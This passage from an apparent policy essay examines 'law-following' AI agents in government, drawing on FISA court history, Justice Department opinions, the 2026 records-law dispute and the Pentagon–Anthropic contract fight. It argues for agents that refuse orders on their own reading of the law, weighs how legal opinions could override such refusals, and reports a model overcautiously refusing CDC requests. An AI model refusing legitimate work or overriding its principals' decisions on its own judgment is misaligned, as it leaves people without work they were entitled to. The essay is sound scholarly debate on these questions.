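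In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that the statute did not authorize the program. The judges called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". They reasoned that the word would limit nothing if the entire nation's records were relevant because some might become useful. The government also argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing the statute in 2010 and 2011, but the judges noted that the program was secret and many members could not have known what they were approving.

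A month later, Congress replaced bulk collection with narrower requests and allowed six months for the changeover. During those months, a surveillance court judge disagreed with the appeals court and let the collection continue. A district judge had also upheld the program, so the meaning of the statute was open to honest dispute. But the appeals court, which heard both sides in public, read the statute much more narrowly than 14 judges who had heard only from the government.

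Appeals were one-sided as well. The government could appeal a denial, but nobody else was in a position to appeal an approval. Until 2015, Congress did not require the court to appoint outside lawyers in cases that raise new legal questions, and the court can still decline if it finds an appointment inappropriate.

### One judge and every agent

O'Keefe and colleagues want randomly drawn panels because they worry that a single district judge could otherwise redirect every law-following agent. Even an honest judge may have an unusual legal philosophy, and people would put more pressure on judges as the stakes rose. The idea of panels comes from certain election cases, which Congress sends to three judges because the public needs to accept the result.

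The surveillance program shows that the worry is realistic. Until January 2006 the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the program. The White House let her read a short legal memo in 2002 but not keep it. In March 2004 several of the country's most senior law enforcement officials were ready to resign over the collection of Internet metadata. After that confrontation, government lawyers looked for a way to restart the collection and settled on a theory to which the judge "seemed amenable", in the words of the NSA Office of the Inspector General. She met Hayden on two successive Saturdays that summer and in July signed an order that revived the collection after less than four months. The order gave the NSA essentially the same authority as before, but specified the data links it could use and limited how many people could see the results.

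Judges on the surveillance court could also reach opposite results. In January 2007 Judge Malcolm Howard accepted a theory that let the NSA wiretap whole communications gateways and choose its foreign targets itself. That April Judge Roger Vinson rejected the theory when the government asked for a renewal. AI agents that followed the court would have changed their behavior twice in four months, depending on which judge was on duty.

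Panels would reduce the risk of a judge approving an illegal request by accident. If each judge wrongly approved one illegal request in ten, and their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would approve one only about 3 percent of the time. But if the appeals court in New York was right, 14 judges made the same mistake in approving the telephone records program, probably because they all worked from the same one-sided applications and could see that their colleagues had already approved it. Three judges drawn at random would have had the same applications.

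The panel proposal therefore needs additions. Someone should argue against each release and be able to appeal an approval. A ruling could also apply only to the agents in the case until an appeals court confirms it. This would cause some delay, but an emergency clause like FISA's could cover urgent cases. The judges should publish their reading of the statute even when the facts have to remain secret, because Congress can't correct an interpretation that most of its members have never seen.

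### Immunity for the companies

Customers filed about 40 lawsuits against telephone companies after the program became public. In July 2008, before any of the suits reached a verdict, Congress passed the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, with a Senate vote of 69 to 28. The act required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorized the surveillance and that someone had determined it to be lawful. Judges could review whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but not whether the surveillance had been legal. A federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the law in 2011.

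The new immunity mattered mainly to companies that had helped without a court order or a proper certification, because the old law already protected companies that had either one. It gave nothing to those that had refused. There was a fair case for the companies that helped. They had received an urgent request from the government weeks after an attack that killed almost 3,000 people, and they were not allowed to see the legal opinion. It seems harsh to hold them liable for the president's decision, and companies that fear liability may refuse a lawful request next time. But Congress had already solved that problem by telling companies which documents to ask for.

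The same act let the government, operating inside the United States, intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without an order for each target. The inspectors general noted that this authority was broader than the part of Bush's program that he had publicly acknowledged. Releasing the government from that requirement by statute therefore did not keep surveillance narrow, but it did make members of Congress vote on it in public, and they gave this power an expiry date.

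The prospect of such immunity, like the prospect of a pardon, would not persuade a law-following agent to break the law. An AI henchman working for a telephone company would take it into account, and after 2008 it would have a precedent for expecting immunity.

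## Justice Department opinions that bind the executive branch

The NSA's wiretapping program relied on a Justice Department opinion that the White House would not let the agency's own lawyers read. The agency could still rely on it because the department's view of the law normally binds the rest of the executive branch, whether or not it is correct. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) writes its most important opinions. If law-following AI agents also had to accept these opinions, a president could overcome an agent's refusal by finding a lawyer willing to approve the plan.

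### How a legal opinion becomes binding

The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and nobody can carry out a law without deciding what it means. Because the president also holds the executive power, his interpretation binds the people who work under him. Presidents leave most legal questions to the attorney general, whom Congress made responsible for giving legal advice in 1789, and attorneys general pass the hard ones to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Agency lawyers then have to follow the OLC's answer, as Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains. The president can overrule the OLC but rarely does.

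The arrangement is useful because two departments enforcing the same sanctions law should not read it in opposite ways. But it rests on habit more than on any statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* describes agencies as treating OLC opinions as binding "as a matter of custom".

President Trump put part of this custom in writing on February 18, 2025. Under Executive Order 14215, the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general are "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees need permission to present a different reading of the law as the government's position in a regulation or in court. The order also applies to independent agencies, which the White House had controlled less closely.

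The Executive Functions essay accepts that the basic rule is traditional. It objects that the White House had begun to decide legal questions itself, using lawyers chosen for their loyalty, and seemed to be bypassing the OLC. For example, Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States contradicted an earlier OLC opinion. An AI agent is not an employee, so Executive Order 14215 does not obviously cover it. But a department could easily copy the rule into its agents' standing instructions, and might believe it had to.

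Most of what the executive branch does never comes before a judge. Some of it is secret, and some of it gives nobody standing to sue. During the government shutdown of 2018 and 2019, for example, the Interior Department kept some national park services running, and Congress's auditors later found that it had spent the money for them illegally. Visitors to the parks had little reason to sue. When no court is likely to hear a case, the OLC's opinion is often final.

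### The interrogation opinions of 2002

A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to torture prisoners abroad, and defines torture as an act intended to cause severe physical or mental pain or suffering. In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda, and asked whether they were legal. The OLC replied on August 1 with two opinions, which critics called the torture memos. John Yoo largely drafted them, and his superior, Jay Bybee, signed them.

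The first opinion, addressed to the White House counsel, defined severe physical pain as the level that accompanies organ failure or death. It also concluded that Congress could not punish interrogations that the president had ordered for national security. Like Yoo's opinion on surveillance, it did not mention the Supreme Court's decision against President Truman in the steel case. The second opinion, which was secret, approved using ten methods on Abu Zubaydah. They included slamming him against a flexible wall, keeping him awake for up to 11 days, and waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

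CIA officers and contractors relied on the opinions and waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month. The agency's inspector general later found that interrogators had used far more water than the OLC had been told. An AI agent might have been asked to plan the sessions or keep the medical logs, and it would have done so if it had to accept OLC opinions. An agent that checked the case law itself would have found that federal prosecutors had convicted a Texas sheriff in 1983 for using water to force confessions, a case that neither opinion mentioned.

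The first opinion leaked in June 2004, soon after photographs appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Jack Goldsmith, who by then headed the OLC, withdrew it that month. In the replacement, the OLC dropped the argument about presidential power and the comparison with organ failure, but stated in a footnote that the methods it had already approved were still lawful. It approved waterboarding again in May 2005. Two days after taking office in 2009, President Obama told officials to stop relying on the Bush administration's interrogation opinions, and the OLC withdrew the most important remaining ones that April.

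By then the interrogators had several protections. In 2005 Congress gave them a defense if they had used officially approved methods that a person of ordinary sense would not have known were illegal, and a year later it made the defense retroactive to September 11, 2001. Attorney General Eric Holder announced in 2009 that he would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within the OLC's guidance. A prosecutor examined cases that went beyond the guidance, including two deaths in custody, and closed the last of them in 2012 without charging anyone.

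The lawyers also escaped punishment. Price recounts in *Reliance on Executive Constitutional Interpretation*, a 2020 law review article, that an internal ethics investigation concluded they had shown "poor judgment". The department called it a "close question" whether the key lawyer had given misleading advice intentionally or recklessly.

### The Presidential Records Act

For most of American history, presidents owned their official papers and took them home when they left office. That changed after Watergate, when Richard Nixon made an agreement that would have let him destroy his White House tapes. Congress passed a law in 1974 to take control of Nixon's records, and the Supreme Court upheld it three years later in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*.

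The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made the records of every later president public property. The president must document and preserve official business, and may discard a record only if it has no further value and the archivist, who runs the National Archives, has given written views on discarding it. If the archivist thinks Congress might want the record, the president has to wait 60 days before discarding it. The public can usually request records five years after a president leaves office, though the president can keep some kinds closed for twelve.

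The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) advises that the whole Act is invalid and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". The White House counsel had requested the opinion, which the office released on April 1, 2026.

The OLC reasoned that Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and that none of them supports the Act:

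- Congress may seek documents that help it to write laws, but saving every record for posterity serves no particular law.
- Congress may regulate the agencies it created, but the Constitution created the presidency.
- Congress may pass laws that help the president to do his job, whereas this one burdens him. Advisers may also speak less candidly if the public will one day read what they wrote.

The opinion's best evidence is historical. Congress used to buy presidents' papers instead of demanding them, and an appeals court said in 1992 that presidents before Nixon had complete control over them. But Congress may have a power for a long time without using it, and the Supreme Court's decision against Nixon weighed against the OLC's conclusion. The OLC pointed out that the earlier law in that case concerned the records of one disgraced president, who had not disputed Congress's basic power to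 pass it, and added that the Court had been wrong anyway. The OLC advised the president to act as if the Court had already overruled its decision, although government lawyers could have asked the Court to do so.

In *A New Low?*, Shaub (2026), a former OLC lawyer, finds a more basic flaw. The 52-page opinion never mentions the Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules for federal property, even though the Justice Department relied mainly on that clause to defend the 1974 law. The OLC also told Congress in 1978 that it could legislate to preserve presidential papers, and the new opinion plays down that testimony in a footnote. Christopher Fonzone, a former head of the OLC, reached the opposite conclusion from the new opinion in Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*.

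The day after the OLC released its opinion, White House counsel David Warrington told staff to keep preserving emails and documents. They needed to keep a text message only if it was the sole record of a decision or contained information not available elsewhere, and he encouraged them to copy such information into an email or memo. A copied text would no longer be unique, so almost no texts would survive. The instructions did not cover records that Trump or Vice President Vance created themselves. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer could not promise that Trump would notify the archivist before destroying records.

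Historians and watchdog groups sued within a week, and press freedom advocates followed. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's complaint cites the February 2025 order as requiring compliance with all of the attorney general's legal opinions. On May 20, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the plaintiffs in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026). He found that they had standing because they regularly request presidential records and could lose access to any the White House failed to keep. He also found the Act probably constitutional under both the Property Clause and Congress's power to organize the executive branch. He doubted that the Act was as burdensome as claimed, since every president for almost 50 years had complied with it, including Trump in his first term.

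Bates ordered White House offices and aides to comply with the Act and stop relying on the OLC's opinion. According to CBS News, the order took effect on May 26 and binds aides including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and her deputy Stephen Miller. It does not bind Trump, because courts generally do not direct how a president performs his official duties. Bates also left out Vance and the National Archives, which had said it was still preserving the records it held.

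The government appealed. At a hearing on October 16, the appeals judges pressed its lawyer to name a limit on the president's authority over his work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The judges had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, and the case could still reach the Supreme Court, as Johnson (2026) points out in *Do Americans own the president's papers?*

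### An override without a key

If designers had told every government AI agent to treat OLC opinions as the law, an agent would have refused on March 31, 2026, to delete an aide's official messages from a personal phone. Two days later it would have agreed, although nobody had entered a password, changed its instructions or amended the statute. If Bates is right, the deletion would have been illegal on both days, so the opinion would have worked as an override until his order took effect nearly eight weeks later, too late to recover the deleted messages.

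An opinion can do more than a technical key, which might release one agent for one task. The OLC advised that an entire statute no longer applied, much as James II suspended the religious laws. An opinion also makes the release look lawful to the people who carry it out, so they are less likely to object or to tell a reporter.

However, a president can't always get the opinion he wants. The OLC has career lawyers and decades of precedents, and the Executive Functions essay, though critical of Trump, says the office has often blocked presidents' plans. Whoever signs an opinion may later have to defend it, and a successor may withdraw it, as Goldsmith did. But the president appoints the head of the OLC and can ignore the office. Under the 2025 order, he can also issue a controlling opinion himself. An agent that accepted such opinions would constrain a president only as long as he wanted honest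 legal advice.

Designers could make OLC opinions binding on AI agents only when they conclude that an action is illegal. Every agent would then decline to take that action, which would preserve much of the benefit of having one authority. If the OLC advised that an action was legal, an agent would consider its reasons but could still refuse. An agent that misread a statute would therefore sometimes hold up lawful work, and the department would have to have a person do it or ask a court to rule.

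### Whether refusal would intrude on the president's authority

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether such a refusal fits with the president's authority to interpret the law. The question is serious because, if agents did most of the government's work, their refusal could stop a president from using a constitutional power, before any judge had considered the matter.

In *The Most Dangerous Branch* (1994), the law professor Michael Stokes Paulsen argues that the president need not defer to judges' reading of the Constitution. Judges refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes because their duty to the Constitution comes first, and Paulsen reasons that the president has the same duty because he also swears an oath to it. Paulsen accepts that this could allow a president to disregard a court's judgment, as Lincoln did in Merryman's case. Most defenders of independent presidential interpretation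 do not go that far.

They have some good historical examples. Thomas Jefferson pardoned people convicted under the Sedition Act, which he thought unconstitutional although judges had enforced it. But the Constitution lets presidents pardon for any reason, so Jefferson broke no statute. Woodrow Wilson is a harder example. In 1920 he dismissed a postmaster without the Senate's consent, which a statute required, and in 1926 the Supreme Court held that the statute was unconstitutional. If Wilson's staff had refused to send the dismissal, the Court might not have ruled on it.

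Those who favor judicial supremacy answer that somebody must have the last word. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), after Arkansas officials resisted school desegregation, the Supreme Court held that its reading of the Constitution binds officials who disagree with it. The law professors Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer defended this in 1997 by arguing that law exists partly to settle disputes, which it can't do if each official follows it only when persuaded. A 2026 letter to the OLC on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee similarly treats the records law as binding until Congress repeals it or the Supreme Court strikes it down. But the Court can be badly wrong, as it was in 1857 when it held that Black Americans could not be citizens.

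A law-following agent does not require a complete answer to this debate. Presidents have a right to reach their own view of the law, but it doesn't follow that Congress must pay for machines that will act on it. Courts recognize the powers that belong to the president alone, such as the pardon power, so an agent that followed the courts' reading of the law would help a president use them. A president whose agents refuse an order can still give it to a person, so the objection to such agents becomes strong only if no people are left to do the work.

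Price weighs both sides, though his subject is whether to punish officials who relied on a mistaken opinion. It seems unfair to tell an employee that an act is legal and then prosecute him for it. The executive also needs some room to interpret the Constitution. But if reliance were always a defense, the executive could suspend a criminal statute by writing an opinion. Price adds that protecting people who rely on legal advice encourages officials to ask for it but also gives them a reason to corrupt it.

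He proposes a different rule for each situation:

| What the official relied on | Protection in later litigation |
|---|---|
| A signed opinion from the OLC or the attorney general | A defense if the government sues or prosecutes, but only where the opinion's conclusions were objectively reasonable |
| Any other executive directive, including one from the president | The same defense, but only where its legal conclusions closely matched earlier opinions of that kind or the court finds them correct |
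| Either kind, in a private suit for damages | No special defense |

This is a sensible compromise for people, but the first of Price's concerns hardly applies to software. An AI agent would not be imprisoned for relying on an OLC opinion, so it needs no protection if the opinion is wrong. Its human supervisor might deserve a defense at trial, but a court could grant one even if the agent were not bound by OLC opinions. O'Keefe and colleagues already cite officials' immunity as a reason to constrain government AI agents, and a defense for relying on OLC opinions would strengthen their argument.

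### Predicting how a court would rule

One idea from the Cambridge workshop is an agent that predicts how courts would rule. It would look up the statute and the precedents, consider the arguments on both sides, and refuse if a court would probably find the action illegal. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) would count only as far as it was likely to persuade a judge.

The OLC has used a similar test. In 1994 its head, Walter Dellinger, advised that a president could decline to carry out a statute he thought unconstitutional if the Supreme Court would probably agree. Dellinger gave presidents more latitude with statutes that limited their own powers. They could disregard those statutes unless convinced that the Court would uphold them.

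On April 3, 2026, before anyone has sued, a White House aide might ask the agent that manages staff phones to delete messages from her personal phone in which she discussed a tariff exemption with a company. She has summarized the discussion in an email. The OLC has advised that the records law is void, and Warrington's instructions allow the deletion. But the law requires staff to copy such messages to an official account within 20 days, and the Supreme Court upheld a similar law in 1977. The agent might estimate an 85 percent chance that a court would uphold the records law, so it would refuse to delete the messages and offer to forward them to her official account. Bates sided with the same view of the law almost seven weeks later.

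The agent should also consider how much harm it would do if its prediction is wrong. Suppose that wrongly deleting a message does ten times as much harm as wrongly keeping one, because someone can always delete it later. Keeping it then has an expected harm of 0.15 (0.15 × 1), and deleting it has an expected harm of 8.5 (0.85 × 10). Keeping the message would still be better even if the OLC had an 80 percent chance of winning. Most decisions are harder, because both choices can do lasting harm. Wrongly delaying a military strike, for example, may be just as irreversible as wrongly ordering it.

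The method goes wrong if the agent predicts who would win the lawsuit instead of what the law requires. Bates found that the plaintiffs probably lacked standing to sue the National Archives. An agent working there could have reasoned like Holmes's bad man, correctly predicted that a court would dismiss the case, and illegally destroyed records. The agent has to predict how a court would rule if it heard the case, knew all the facts and decided only whether the action was legal. For secret programs, there may never be such a ruling to check the prediction against.

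The agent's prediction also depends on which court it considers. The Supreme Court has grown more protective of presidents since 1977, and an agent might predict that the present justices would strike down the records law. If it acted on that prediction, it would disregard the precedent before the Court had overruled it. Lower courts are not allowed to do this, so the agent could follow the same rule and predict how a lower court would decide. It would then follow existing law, but it would also have to obey a bad precedent until someone else got it changed.

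Predictions of court rulings are least reliable on questions that courts have barely considered, which are the ones where officials most want advice. In 2017 the researchers Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman described a statistical model that correctly predicted about 70 percent of Supreme Court decisions over two centuries. Today's language models may do better, but even a skilled forecaster can't give a confident answer when the judges would be divided. Designers would still have to decide whether an agent should go ahead when a court is as likely to rule an action illegal as legal.

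The executive could also tamper with the agent's predictions. It could order a model trained heavily on OLC opinions, which favor presidential power, or give the agent only the facts that support its case, as it did with the surveillance court. Someone outside the executive would have to test the agent's predictions against rulings issued after its training, and test again whenever the department changed the model.

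## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of AI

A department can avoid a rule about who may override an AI agent's refusal by buying an agent that doesn't refuse. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and blacklisted the company when it refused.

### The ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. They later got their own version, Claude Gov, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*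 (2026), the Pentagon did not regard these terms as a security risk at the time. Its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to a new internal platform and told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in a memo on January 9, 2026. He promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

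Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exclusions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. Amodei did not think Claude was reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

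Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

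These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. The second is closer to an override. If the government can compel a company to supply a model without its limits, the executive can remove the model's refusals even when the company objects. Hegseth did not carry out the second threat, so no court had to decide whether the Act allows this.

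Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and told defense contractors to stop doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, accepting use for all lawful purposes (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force. He said the department already followed both principles in law and policy. Limits that depend on law and policy can weaken if either changes, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

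### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth's formal determination of March 3 rested on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

The California case concerned section 3252, a procurement law. Just Security describes it as a narrow power to protect the Pentagon's most sensitive systems by bypassing its usual contracting process. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

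Lin thought the government's evidence was slim. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government had first argued that Anthropic had a back door into its models after delivery, but it retreated from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

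The Pentagon's behavior supported her. Just after the blacklisting, it kept negotiating with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas. These talks make it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic.

But Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her ruling protects a supplier from punishment without giving anyone a right to make the government use a model with limits.

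### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because Congress had given that court sole authority over cases under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

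On September 25 the court ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon. The 2018 law is broader than section 3252 because it covers acts by any person, not only an adversary. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" neutrally, as arranging or controlling something skillfully, and read "deny" as declining to allow something. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, quotes both definitions.

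On that reading, a supplier can meet the definition without a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off, but Katsas replied that the company influences Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the ruling, quotes these passages.

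The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The Pentagon had given no notice before the exclusion, but it sent its supporting materials on March 19, let Anthropic respond, and rejected its response in June. The majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

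Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of the hostile acts listed before it and concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. Henderson did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of such terms.

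Her reading seems better, because under the majority's definition almost any company that restricts what customers do with its software could count as a security risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Still, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, so a judge could reasonably hesitate to apply it to them all.

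The two rulings only partly overlap. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But Lin found that the Pentagon was retaliating for criticism, while the majority found that it acted because of a contract dispute.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) says the full court will probably agree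 to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Refusing lawful orders and refusing illegal ones

Anthropic's exclusions prohibited some lawful uses. Suppose the Pentagon could lawfully buy the location records of millions of Americans and use Claude to build a profile of each person. Anthropic's terms would rule this out as mass surveillance, but a law-following agent would do it because it is legal. The agent would also help run an autonomous weapon if the weapon and its use complied with the law of war.

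Conversely, if an officer asked for one American's private email without a warrant or any emergency authority, a law-following agent would refuse, even though Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance might not cover a search of one person.

The exclusions also differed from an agent's refusal because, as Lin found, they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them with technology or directly see how the Pentagon used its models. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If the Pentagon had broken its promise, Anthropic might have learned of it from news reports and then sued. A law-following agent would refuse before doing anything illegal, and its manufacturer would not need to know about the order.

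In principle, "any lawful use" is compatible with law-following AI. A supplier that promises to support every lawful use can keep that promise with an agent that refuses only illegal orders. An administration that says it wants AI only for lawful purposes has no obvious reason to object to such an agent.

The contract language does not settle who decides whether a use is lawful. The Pentagon would naturally rely on its own lawyers, who must follow the Justice Department opinions that bind the executive branch. If "lawful" means lawful in the executive's opinion, the supplier must deliver an agent that accepts the executive's legal conclusions, and the term works as an override whenever those conclusions are wrong.

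The contract's terms could have mattered for the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which the surveillance court approved for years before an appeals court found it unauthorized. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the NSA could have insisted that an AI supplier help analyze the records. Anthropic's exclusion would probably have barred the work from the beginning. A law-following agent might have helped or refused, since it could have relied on the surveillance court's orders but would also have had reason to doubt them. Anthropic's kind of limit is useful in such cases because it does not depend on anyone correctly judging whether a statute authorizes a secret program.

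The D.C. Circuit's ruling also creates a legal risk for suppliers of law-following agents. Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers approve a new surveillance program, and an agent trained to predict court rulings refuses to take part. Under the majority's definitions, designing the agent to decline some requests could count as manipulating the product to deny a function. The supplier's respect for the law would be no defense, because motives do not matter. The supplier could answer that its contract covered only lawful uses and that this one was unlawful. The majority did not consider such a case, and a court might well accept that answer. But a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may prefer selling a more compliant agent to testing that argument in court.

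### The Pentagon's case and the critics' case

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Trump more angrily accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Both remarks rest on a serious argument. Voters choose the president, and Congress makes the laws of war binding and pays for the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. Missile manufacturers don't pick targets, and by the same reasoning an AI company shouldn't decide how the military uses its models.

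The practical argument for the demand is reliability. Michael's memo said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations. Still, a commander would want to know before a raid begins whether a supplier considers it a prohibited use.

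In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepts that national security must not end judicial review and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on critical work while reserving control over lawful military uses, and he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

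Models sometimes refuse government work for bad reasons. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which turned down some of its requests, even though a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result, but it had to depend on the company for the fix.

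These are good reasons to choose another supplier, a switch Anthropic had offered to make easier, but weak reasons to tell every defense contractor to avoid the company. Every AI company influences future versions of its models, so if that influence makes a supplier dangerous, all of them are dangerous, including the one that signed a contract that evening.

Critics of the ruling worry most about its effect on other suppliers. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to give in to Hegseth or risk the same label. CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, argues that the decision turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce companies in negotiations. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their support is more impressive than a trade association's because their employers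 stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

The democratic argument is much weaker when an agent refuses only illegal orders, but the reliability argument is weakened less. An agent that stops in the middle of an operation because it misreads the law endangers the soldiers who depend on it as much as one that stops to enforce a company's policy. A supplier of law-following agents would therefore have to show that they rarely refuse lawful orders. The Pentagon could test this before using them and keep people ready to take over.

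### A contract clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, addressed the same issue in a draft contract clause. The draft barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies but made an exception for legal requirements.

That is close to the line between Anthropic's exclusions and law-following AI. A supplier could not sell an agency a model that declined lawful surveillance work because the company disliked surveillance. It could presumably sell one that declined to open people's mail without a warrant, if the exception covers laws that bind the agency and not only those that bind the supplier. This condition matters because many of the laws that protect the public from the government, including most of the Bill of Rights, impose no duties on a software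 company. If the exception covered only the supplier's own legal duties, an agent could refuse to violate an export ban but could not refuse to carry out an unconstitutional search.

Someone must also decide when an exception of this kind applies. If an agency can declare that no legal requirement applies, and the supplier must accept this, the exception protects only the refusals the agency agrees with. A better clause would let the AI agent keep refusing until a court had ruled, and let the agency give the task to a person in the meantime.

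GSA revised the draft in June. The executive can easily change a protection that exists only in the government's contract terms, because it writes those terms. A future administration could delete an exception for legal requirements without asking Congress, and suppliers that wanted the business would have to sign.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has also tried to build limits into the model itself. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and is used in training. Because people who seize power illegitimately need others to cooperate, Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

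Claude should judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate partly by how people are pursuing it, for example whether they are winning an election or using fraud or coercion to get around constitutional limits. It should also consider whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy is on a short list of things Claude should never do, whatever the instructions or arguments.

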